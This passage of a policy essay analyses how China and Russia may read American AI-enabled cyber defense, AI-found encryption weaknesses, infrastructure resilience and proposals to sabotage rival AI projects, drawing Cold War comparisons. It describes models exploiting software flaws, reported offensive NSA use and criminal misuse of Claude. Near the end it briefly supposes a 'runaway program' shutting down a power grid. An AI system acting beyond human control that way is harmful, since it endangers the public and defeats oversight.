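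The rival has to trust the vaccine enough to use it, and may suspect the other side has kept something back. Cooperating with third countries doesn't solve this problem, since Moscow based its accusation on American help for Ukrainian laboratories. Tucker hoped the United States and Russia would do biodefense research together, but Russia had refused to share the modified anthrax strain and kept its military laboratories closed. Sharing AI tools is difficult too. OpenAI has long excluded Russia and mainland China from its ordinary services, so scientists there may be unable to use GPT-Rosalind, even though vetted organizations elsewhere can. Washington could more easily offer these countries the vaccines and drugs that such tools help produce than the tools themselves.

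## AI-enabled protection of networks, infrastructure and society

Engineers who find a software flaw often check how serious it is by writing an exploit, a program that uses the flaw to break in. The same exploit can be used to attack any system that hasn't yet been repaired. A rival therefore has better reason to worry about AI-enabled cybersecurity than about a fallout shelter, and China's minister of state security has publicly named two American models as a danger. But because the main American programs are less than a year old and the private papers of the governments watching them are closed, we know much less about foreign governments' reactions to them than about the American reaction to Soviet civil defense.

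### Project Glasswing

In April 2026 Anthropic announced that its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. Anthropic did not release the model to the public. According to its *Project Glasswing* (2026), the company gave the model to eleven partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organizations that build or maintain important software. It also offered them up to $100 million of free use.

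The model found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that let an attacker crash a machine just by connecting to it. It found another flaw in the video software FFmpeg, in a line of code that automated tools had run five million times without detecting it. It also combined several flaws in Linux to turn an ordinary user's access into complete control of the machine. Anthropic reported the flaws to the programs' maintainers, who fixed them.

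Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the project's partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws by June. The company was adding about 150 organizations at the time, and in October it opened a broader program that security professionals can apply to join.

The number of flaws found measures effort, much as the CIA's count of shelters did, but it is a poor measure of safety. As an invented example, suppose a network has 100 serious flaws and an attacker has a 10 percent chance of finding each one, so it is almost certain to find at least one. If the defender repairs 95 of them, that chance falls to 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41 percent. But if the attacker also gets a better model that raises its chance of finding each remaining flaw to 30 percent, its chance of finding at least one rises to 83 percent. The repairs were still worth making, but the attacker's better model has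 undone most of their benefit.

The research group Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026) and found a real jump in the ability to exploit flaws, but was unsure how much practical difference Mythos made to finding them. If that is right, the clearer gain was in exploitation, the skill that attackers need most.

### The encryption warnings of December 2026

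Much of the encryption on the internet relies on mathematical problems that are easy to set and very hard to solve. Engineers have known for decades that a large quantum computer could solve some of them, so the U.S. National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has published "post-quantum" standards that rely on different problems. The National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and protects American ones, was already promoting the switch to these standards. On September 30, the NSA (2026) announced new measures to protect the government's most sensitive systems, citing the threat from quantum computers.

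AI then made the change more urgent. On December 2, the NSA (2026) told the owners of those systems to "immediately accelerate" it, because AI companies had privately disclosed discoveries that weakened some encryption now in use. Eight companies backed the call the same day in OpenAI's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography*. Three days later, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said jointly that each had found mathematical weaknesses while testing unreleased models. They had told the U.S. government first, and they did not name the algorithms or publish their methods. They also brought forward the upgrade of their own systems to the first half of 2027.

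The public messages were hard to reconcile. *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat* (Paoletto, 2026) reports that the NSA and two other federal offices said the discoveries "do not present an immediate and widespread threat." But Matthew Prince, the head of the internet company Cloudflare, wrote that he had been briefed and that it was "a big deal." He advised organizations to assume that anything using RSA or elliptic curves, the two most common methods, could be at risk, according to *Anthropic and OpenAI speed up plans for new security to 2027* (Ma, 2026). Cryptocurrencies plunged. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) quotes an American official who added that people didn't have to hoard food.

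A rival could find this alarming for a reason that has nothing to do with quantum computers. Whoever understands the weaknesses may be able to read other governments' messages until they change their encryption, and messages that someone has already copied will stay exposed afterward. The mathematician Michele Mosca expressed the problem as an inequality. Data is in danger if

x + y > z

where x is how long the data must stay secret, y is how long the switch to new encryption will take, and z is how long it will be before someone can break the old encryption. If a diplomatic cable must stay secret for ten years, the switch takes two years and a rival can break the code in five, the sum is 12 and the cable is in danger. An instant switch would protect new cables but not the ones the rival has already stored. The NSA says that adversaries are collecting encrypted information for this purpose.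 Officials in Beijing and Moscow presumably assume that the NSA collects theirs.

A sudden change in how a country protects its communications can also be a warning of war. The Japanese navy changed its ships' radio call signs on November 1, 1941, and again on December 1. Call signs normally lasted about six months, and American naval intelligence in Hawaii read the second change as a step toward large-scale operations. Japan attacked Pearl Harbor six days later.

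In December 2026, by contrast, Washington told everyone to change. The NIST standards are public, and any government can adopt them. An intelligence agency that mainly wanted to read foreign messages would have kept quiet, as Britain did until the 1970s about breaking the German Enigma cipher. The announcement is good evidence that American officials cared more about closing the weakness than about exploiting it for as long as possible, but it doesn't show that they refrained from exploiting it in the meantime. The companies are withholding the exact dates of their discoveries, so outsiders can't work out how long the U.S. government knew before it issued the warning.

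Foreign governments also have some reason to distrust the replacement. In 2013, documents leaked by Edward Snowden led to reports that the NSA had put a back door into a random-number generator approved by NIST, which withdrew the generator the following year. In February 2025, a Chinese standards institute asked cryptographers to propose new post-quantum algorithms for China's own standards. A government that distrusts the American standards will take longer to become safe, and may see American pressure to hurry as part of a trick.

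### Power, water and general resilience

In August 2026 more than 100 companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft, published an open letter warning of the danger to hospitals, water plants and other essential services. It said organizations had only months to prepare for AI-enabled attacks, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026). Some of the preparation is software repair of the kind Glasswing does. In 2025 DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, finished a two-year contest for AI systems that repair the open-source code behind essential services. In the final round the systems found 54 flaws that the organizers had planted and repaired 43 of them, and they also found 18 real flaws.

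Other protections are more ordinary. A power company can keep spare transformers, and a water plant can train staff to run the pumps by hand. Hospitals can keep copies of patient records that don't depend on the network. These measures help whether a foreign army, a criminal or a storm causes the disruption.

In *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024), Jamie Bernardi, Gabriel Mukobi, Hilary Greaves, Lennart Heim and Markus Anderljung make the general argument for these protections. They observe that building a model with any given ability becomes cheaper over time. Governments may be able to supervise the first few companies that can do something dangerous, but probably not the hundreds that follow. Societies therefore also need to adapt, by making harmful uses less likely, blocking the harm when someone tries, and limiting the damage when they succeed. For an attack on a power grid,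 that could mean prosecuting hackers, separating the control systems from the internet, and practicing how to restore electricity.

Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan reach a similar recommendation in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026). They expect AI to improve quickly but think people and institutions will determine how fast it changes society. They consider resilience the most neglected protection against AI's risks. None of these writers presents resilience as a way to win a war. Soviet officials also gave peaceful explanations, as a suspicious reader could point out, but these recommendations would make sense even for a country with no enemies.

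The four steps of the American alarm can be applied to each program.

| Program | Is it large? | Would it work? | Do leaders trust it? | Would it make them readier for war? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glasswing | About 200 organizations and 10,000 serious flaws by June 2026 | Partly, since attackers need only one flaw that remains open | The companies involved publicly warn that defenses are inadequate | It might reduce their fear of cyberattacks, but not of missiles |
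| New encryption | It will eventually affect most devices that send secure messages | Probably, against the known weaknesses, but not for messages already copied | They are hurrying because they don't trust the old encryption | It could keep military plans secret, but would not reduce the damage from a war |
| Essential services and general resilience | Thousands of operators, with very uneven preparation | It shortens outages, though nobody has tested a whole country | No public sign of great confidence | It could make them harder to coerce |

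The clearest difference from the Soviet case is how far leaders trust the protection. Soviet manuals assured citizens that protection worked, whereas American companies and officials have spent much of 2026 telling the public that it doesn't work yet. Some of these companies sell security products and benefit from the alarm. Still, an analyst trying to show that American leaders were overconfident about their networks would find very few public statements to quote.

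### What Beijing and Moscow have said

The clearest official reaction is an article by Chen Yixin, China's minister of state security, in the journal of the country's internet regulator. *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning* (Martin, 2026) reported in September that Chen named Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber as signs of a "disruptive upgrade" in hacking. He wrote that "some countries and organizations" could now find flaws quickly and in large numbers, and that this put China's essential networks at serious risk. He did not allege that anyone had used either model against China, and did not discuss China's own hacking.

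Two weeks earlier, a social media account linked to the state broadcaster had demanded that Washington prove its AI companies were subject to the same safety, disclosure and audit rules before any "substantive" talks, according to Bloomberg's *China Rebukes Anthropic, Sets Terms for Key US-China AI Dialogue* (2026). It also wanted both sides to decide together which dangers were real and which were merely technological competition.

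Chinese officials' private fears are reportedly stronger. People familiar with their thinking told Bloomberg that the officials saw models like Mythos as potential offensive weapons and wondered why Anthropic denied China access for normal purposes. The Standard's *China fears US uses AI models as weapons* gave a similar account, in which Beijing planned no immediate action against American developers but was working on possible countermeasures. These reports rely on anonymous sources and are weaker evidence than Chen's article, but they are consistent with it.

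At a private meeting in Singapore, a representative of a Chinese think tank pressed Anthropic's staff for access to Mythos, and they refused. Telecomlive's *‘Chinese request’ to Anthropic for the AI model that has scared banks* cites a *New York Times* report that the request also alarmed American officials, who thought Beijing had almost certainly approved it. The representative would have made the same request whether the aim was to protect Chinese banks, attack American ones, or both.

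Other Chinese statements are less relevant than they first appear. ABC News' *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development* (2026) describes the foreign ministry's response in September to a call by Anthropic's chief executive for the United States to curb China's AI. The ministry was answering a political proposal, not Glasswing. In November a ministry spokeswoman rejected a British forecast about Chinese hacking and said AI's cybersecurity risks were a common challenge that needed rules under the United Nations, according to Global Times' *China expresses ‘serious concern’ over UK's unfounded ‘cyber challenge’ claims* (2026).

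The Russian evidence is even thinner, because it comes from the trade press, not the government. The computer-security site that had called OpenAI's biology model a recipe for a pandemic also covered Mythos. In June, Antipov (2026), in *Самую закрытую модель Anthropic дали разведке*, reported that the NSA was planning cyber operations with the model, under the motto that the best defense is built through a good attack. In August, Antipov (2026), in *Военные США думали, что избавились от Anthropic*, claimed in a headline that the NSA was secretly testing it on Russian, Chinese, North Korean and Iranian networks. These headlines are evidence only of what Russian specialists read.

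No one argued in any of these reactions that the United States was securing its own networks in order to start a war. The Chinese complaints are about the power to attack and China's exclusion from a useful tool. They are more like complaints about accurate missiles than complaints about shelters.

### What could support the worst-case reading

The Chinese suspicion may also be partly correct. The *Financial Times* reported that the NSA uses Mythos for offensive operations, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Mythos model is reportedly powering NSA offensive cyber ops*. About half a dozen Anthropic engineers work at the agency to adapt the model, which could help the NSA break into networks in China or Iran. It is unclear whether the engineers take part in active operations.

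A Chinese analyst could add other facts from public sources. Anthropic privately warned senior American officials about Mythos before announcing the model, as Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported in March. All eleven of Glasswing's launch partners are based in the United States, and Anthropic does not serve Chinese-controlled companies. In the announcement, it wrote that the United States and its allies "must maintain a decisive lead" in AI. When the encryption weaknesses emerged, Washington briefed Britain's cybersecurity agency, which confirmed to The Record that the discovery was new and valid. There is no public sign that Washington also briefed Beijing.

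Early access to Mythos matters because a software update can reveal the flaw it fixes. When a company publishes an update, hackers compare the new code with the old to find the flaw, then attack people who haven't installed the update. An organization that found the flaw with Mythos can protect itself before the update appears. A Chinese hospital running the same software has to rush to install the update after hackers have already seen it.

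The analyst could conclude from facts like these that Washington was fixing its own weaknesses while keeping its rivals' weaknesses to use in an attack. The two efforts would reinforce each other, as Americans once feared Soviet missiles and shelters would. But this conclusion is conjecture, because the NSA would want to spy on China even if Glasswing didn't exist, and software companies would want to repair their products even if the NSA had no interest in spying.

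Ben Buchanan described a related problem in *The Cybersecurity Dilemma* (2017). A government that wants early warning of attacks may break into a rival's network to see what its hackers are planning. If the rival finds the intruder, it can't tell whether the aim was to watch or to destroy something, because the same access allows both. AI makes this more worrying if it lets a government enter many more networks at once.

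### What counts against it

Company security teams would need better defenses against hackers, fraudsters and spies even if no government were preparing for war. Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) describes eight months of attempts to misuse its models for hacking, fraud and other purposes. Martin (2026), in *Anthropic caught Russia-linked spies using Claude in hacking operations*, reported that a Russia-linked espionage group had used Claude in a campaign against more than 20 government, diplomatic and defense organizations. A Chinese-speaking group that found previously unknown flaws in a major security product included two people whom Anthropic identified as undergraduates in Hunan.

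They also have to worry about accidents. In July 2024 a faulty update from CrowdStrike, now one of the Glasswing partners, crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, grounding flights and disrupting hospitals.

Many of the repairs also help rivals. Chinese companies and government offices run Linux, so fixing a flaw in it protects them once they install the update. The fix also closes an opening the NSA might have used. DARPA arranged for the contestants to publish their repair systems so that anyone could use them. A government preparing to attack would have less reason to give away such repairs and tools, although it could still keep a few flaws secret for its own use.

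The companies are not simply an arm of the state, either. While Anthropic's engineers were working at the NSA, the company was fighting the Defense Department in court. The department had labeled Anthropic a "supply chain risk" after the company tried to restrict the use of its models for mass surveillance and autonomous drones. A foreign analyst might dismiss the lawsuit as staged. Hines thought American analysts had made that mistake with Moscow when they treated signs of disagreement among Soviet leaders as deception.

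The strongest objection is that secure networks do not stop nuclear weapons. Even if the United States repaired every flaw in its power grid, a Chinese or Russian warhead would do as much damage to an American city. American leaders would still fear retaliation, so better cybersecurity alone could not give them the freedom of action that Nitze feared shelters would give Moscow.

AI-enabled network defense could still reduce a rival's leverage in a smaller conflict. In February 2024 American agencies reported that Chinese state hackers known as Volt Typhoon had been inside some energy, water, transport and communications networks for at least five years, apparently to be able to disrupt those networks in a crisis. Beijing denies this. According to the *Wall Street Journal*, Chinese officials at a meeting in Geneva that December indirectly linked such intrusions to American support for Taiwan.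 If the access was meant to discourage Washington from defending the island, removing the hackers weakens a Chinese deterrent, even though the work is defensive. CSIS's *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition* noted that state-linked hackers were still inside American infrastructure when the two presidents met in May 2026.

### Attacks on nuclear command

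Retaliation would be less certain if hackers could disable the networks that carry the order to launch. This danger comes from using AI to attack networks rather than protect them, but the same model can do both. In *Hacking Nuclear Stability* (2023), Jacquelyn Schneider, Benjamin Schechter and Rachael Shaffer studied the problem through a war game with 580 players. They gave some groups a secret way to attack the enemy's nuclear command network and told some that their own network might be vulnerable.

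Fear of being vulnerable did not lead players to use nuclear weapons right away, but it did encourage some to let computers or lower-ranking officers make launch decisions, which raises the risk of an accident. The greater danger came from players who had a cyber weapon and trusted it too much, because they planned more aggressive attacks on the enemy's nuclear forces. This supports one part of the four-step argument, that confidence makes people bolder. But rather than trusting a shelter, these players trusted a weapon, as Danilevich said the Soviet General Staff had done.

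A survey experiment is more reassuring about smaller attacks. In *Escalation firebreaks in the cyber, conventional, and nuclear domains*, Sarah Kreps and Jacquelyn Schneider (2019) found that Americans were less willing to escalate after a cyberattack than after a conventional attack that did the same damage. Neither experiment tested how people respond when a rival makes its own networks safer, which matters most here. The players and respondents also faced no real danger, and most were not people who would make such decisions.

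Hardened command networks give leaders less reason to fire early, as do the stronger missile silos that Jervis considered purely defensive. A rival should therefore want its opponent to protect these networks well, though it might not like seeing the work done.

### When the AI lead itself is the threat

Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI, argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that a rival could go to war over AI without considering shelters or networks. They reason that a country far ahead in AI might develop weapons or defenses that nobody else could match, and that its rivals would expect this and try to stop it first.

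*Superintelligence Strategy* argues that the threat of sabotage or attack could keep the peace, an idea it calls Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after mutual assured destruction. If one country made a bid for dominance through AI, others could spy on the project, then covertly sabotage it, then launch cyberattacks on its data centers and power supply, and finally bomb them. Knowing this should deter every country from making the bid. The paper recommends building data centers away from cities so that an attack on one would not kill many people.

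On this theory, data centers are hostages, much as cities were during the Cold War. Protecting them against sabotage would then be destabilizing for the same reason shelters were supposed to be. Anthropic and OpenAI said in a joint statement that they had tightened security around their most capable models. Someone who accepts the theory could interpret this as an attempt to escape deterrence, even though the companies also have to keep the models away from thieves and terrorists. Hendrycks and his coauthors want such people kept out too, and it is hard to build security that stops a criminal gang but not a foreign intelligence service.

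Critics doubt that the threat would work. *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage* (2025), by the RAND researchers Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr, objects that assured destruction relies on punishing an attack that has already happened, whereas this plan relies on attacking first to prevent something that might happen. Sabotage might only delay a project, and it could start the war it was meant to avoid. Jason Ross Arnold's *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that governments would struggle to tell how close a rival was to superintelligence, so they might miss a real breakthrough or attack because of an imaginary one.

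Arnold's objection seems the most serious, because it applies even if both sides want peace. American analysts could count Soviet bunkers but couldn't see what the Soviets expected, and outsiders can learn even less by looking at a data center. A satellite image can show its size, but not whether it is being used to train a dangerous model or to answer customers' questions. In December the public learned only that researchers at two companies had found weaknesses in important encryption while testing unreleased models. Such partial news could support almost any guess about what else those models can do.

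The strategy is a proposal by three Americans, and nothing public suggests that China or Russia has adopted it. But it shows that a worst-case reading of AI progress already has respectable supporters in the United States. A Chinese official who followed Team B's rule of taking a rival's writings seriously could cite it as evidence of how Americans would respond to a Chinese lead.

### Ways to reassure a rival

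Sharing repairs is probably the best available signal of defensive intent. Because a repair closes a flaw for everyone, a government that releases one gives up the chance to exploit that flaw, which is almost no loss if it only wants safety. Sharing the model that found the flaw is much riskier, because the recipient could use it to find and exploit other flaws. Anthropic could therefore refuse China access to Mythos and still do a good deal to reassure the Chinese government by getting repairs to Chinese users quickly.

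It is hard to prove that nobody has kept the best software flaws back. Since 2017 the U.S. government has had a published process for deciding which flaws to report to software makers and which to keep for spying. China has required companies since 2021 to report new flaws to its industry ministry within 48 hours, and in 2022 Microsoft suggested that this might help Beijing collect them for use as weapons. Both systems look like stockpiling from abroad, even though they seem routine at home.

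Glasswing includes a modest way to make secrecy easier to check. When Anthropic found flaws that it could not yet discuss, it published a cryptographic hash, a short string of characters computed from the details. The hash doesn't reveal the details, but if the company publishes them later, anyone can recompute it and confirm that the text hasn't changed. AI companies could do the same with the reports they give the government about encryption. Once those reports were published, other countries would learn how long Washington had known about each weakness. They still couldn't tell whether the companies had left something out, a problem that also affects declarations under the Biological Weapons Convention.

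Disclosure can also do harm. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) describes two attacks that Mythos helped find, one on a proposed digital signature scheme and one on a weakened form of the widely used cipher AES. Anthropic could publish them safely because neither affected any system in use. The December discoveries did affect systems in use, so publishing the methods would have helped attackers before defenders could respond. The companies had a good reason for secrecy, but foreign governments had no way to verify that reason.

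As a compromise, Washington could tell Beijing which algorithms to replace, and by when, a few days before telling the public, without explaining how the attack works. But a skilled team could learn something just from knowing which algorithms are vulnerable, and American officials would have to accept that Chinese intelligence might work out the attack before American hospitals had upgraded. They might reasonably decide that publicly warning everyone at the same time was fairer and safer. In that case, they could at least avoid briefing allies long before rivals.

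Talks between the United States and China have begun, but slowly. In May 2026, MacCarthy and Schonander argued in *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority* that Mythos had made a dialogue on AI risks urgent, and that it should start by building a common understanding instead of negotiating specific commitments. Republic World's *Trump–Xi Summit Puts AI Rivalry in Spotlight Amid Mythos Model Shockwaves* reported that analysts were discussing an AI hotline at the time. After the two presidents met again in September, Washington announced a regular AI dialogue and a channel for AI incidents. In November, Trump said that he and Xi had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details. These talks have already gone further than Carter's 1977 proposal to limit civil defense did, but the two sides have not yet published any commitments.

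An incident channel could be useful in a narrow but important case. If an AI system shut down part of China's power grid, Beijing would need to know quickly whether a government, a criminal or a runaway program was responsible. An American official could use the channel to deny responsibility, share technical evidence and offer help. Washington and Moscow set up a similar channel for cyber incidents in 2013, using an existing communications link for nuclear matters. The Obama administration used it in October 2016 to warn Moscow about interference in the American election.

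The new channel would also work only if both governments answered it. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese surveillance balloon, the Pentagon asked for a call between the two countries' defense ministers, and China declined. The channel would be more valuable if both governments used it for small incidents first, so that officials knew whom to call and had some experience of how truthful the answers were.
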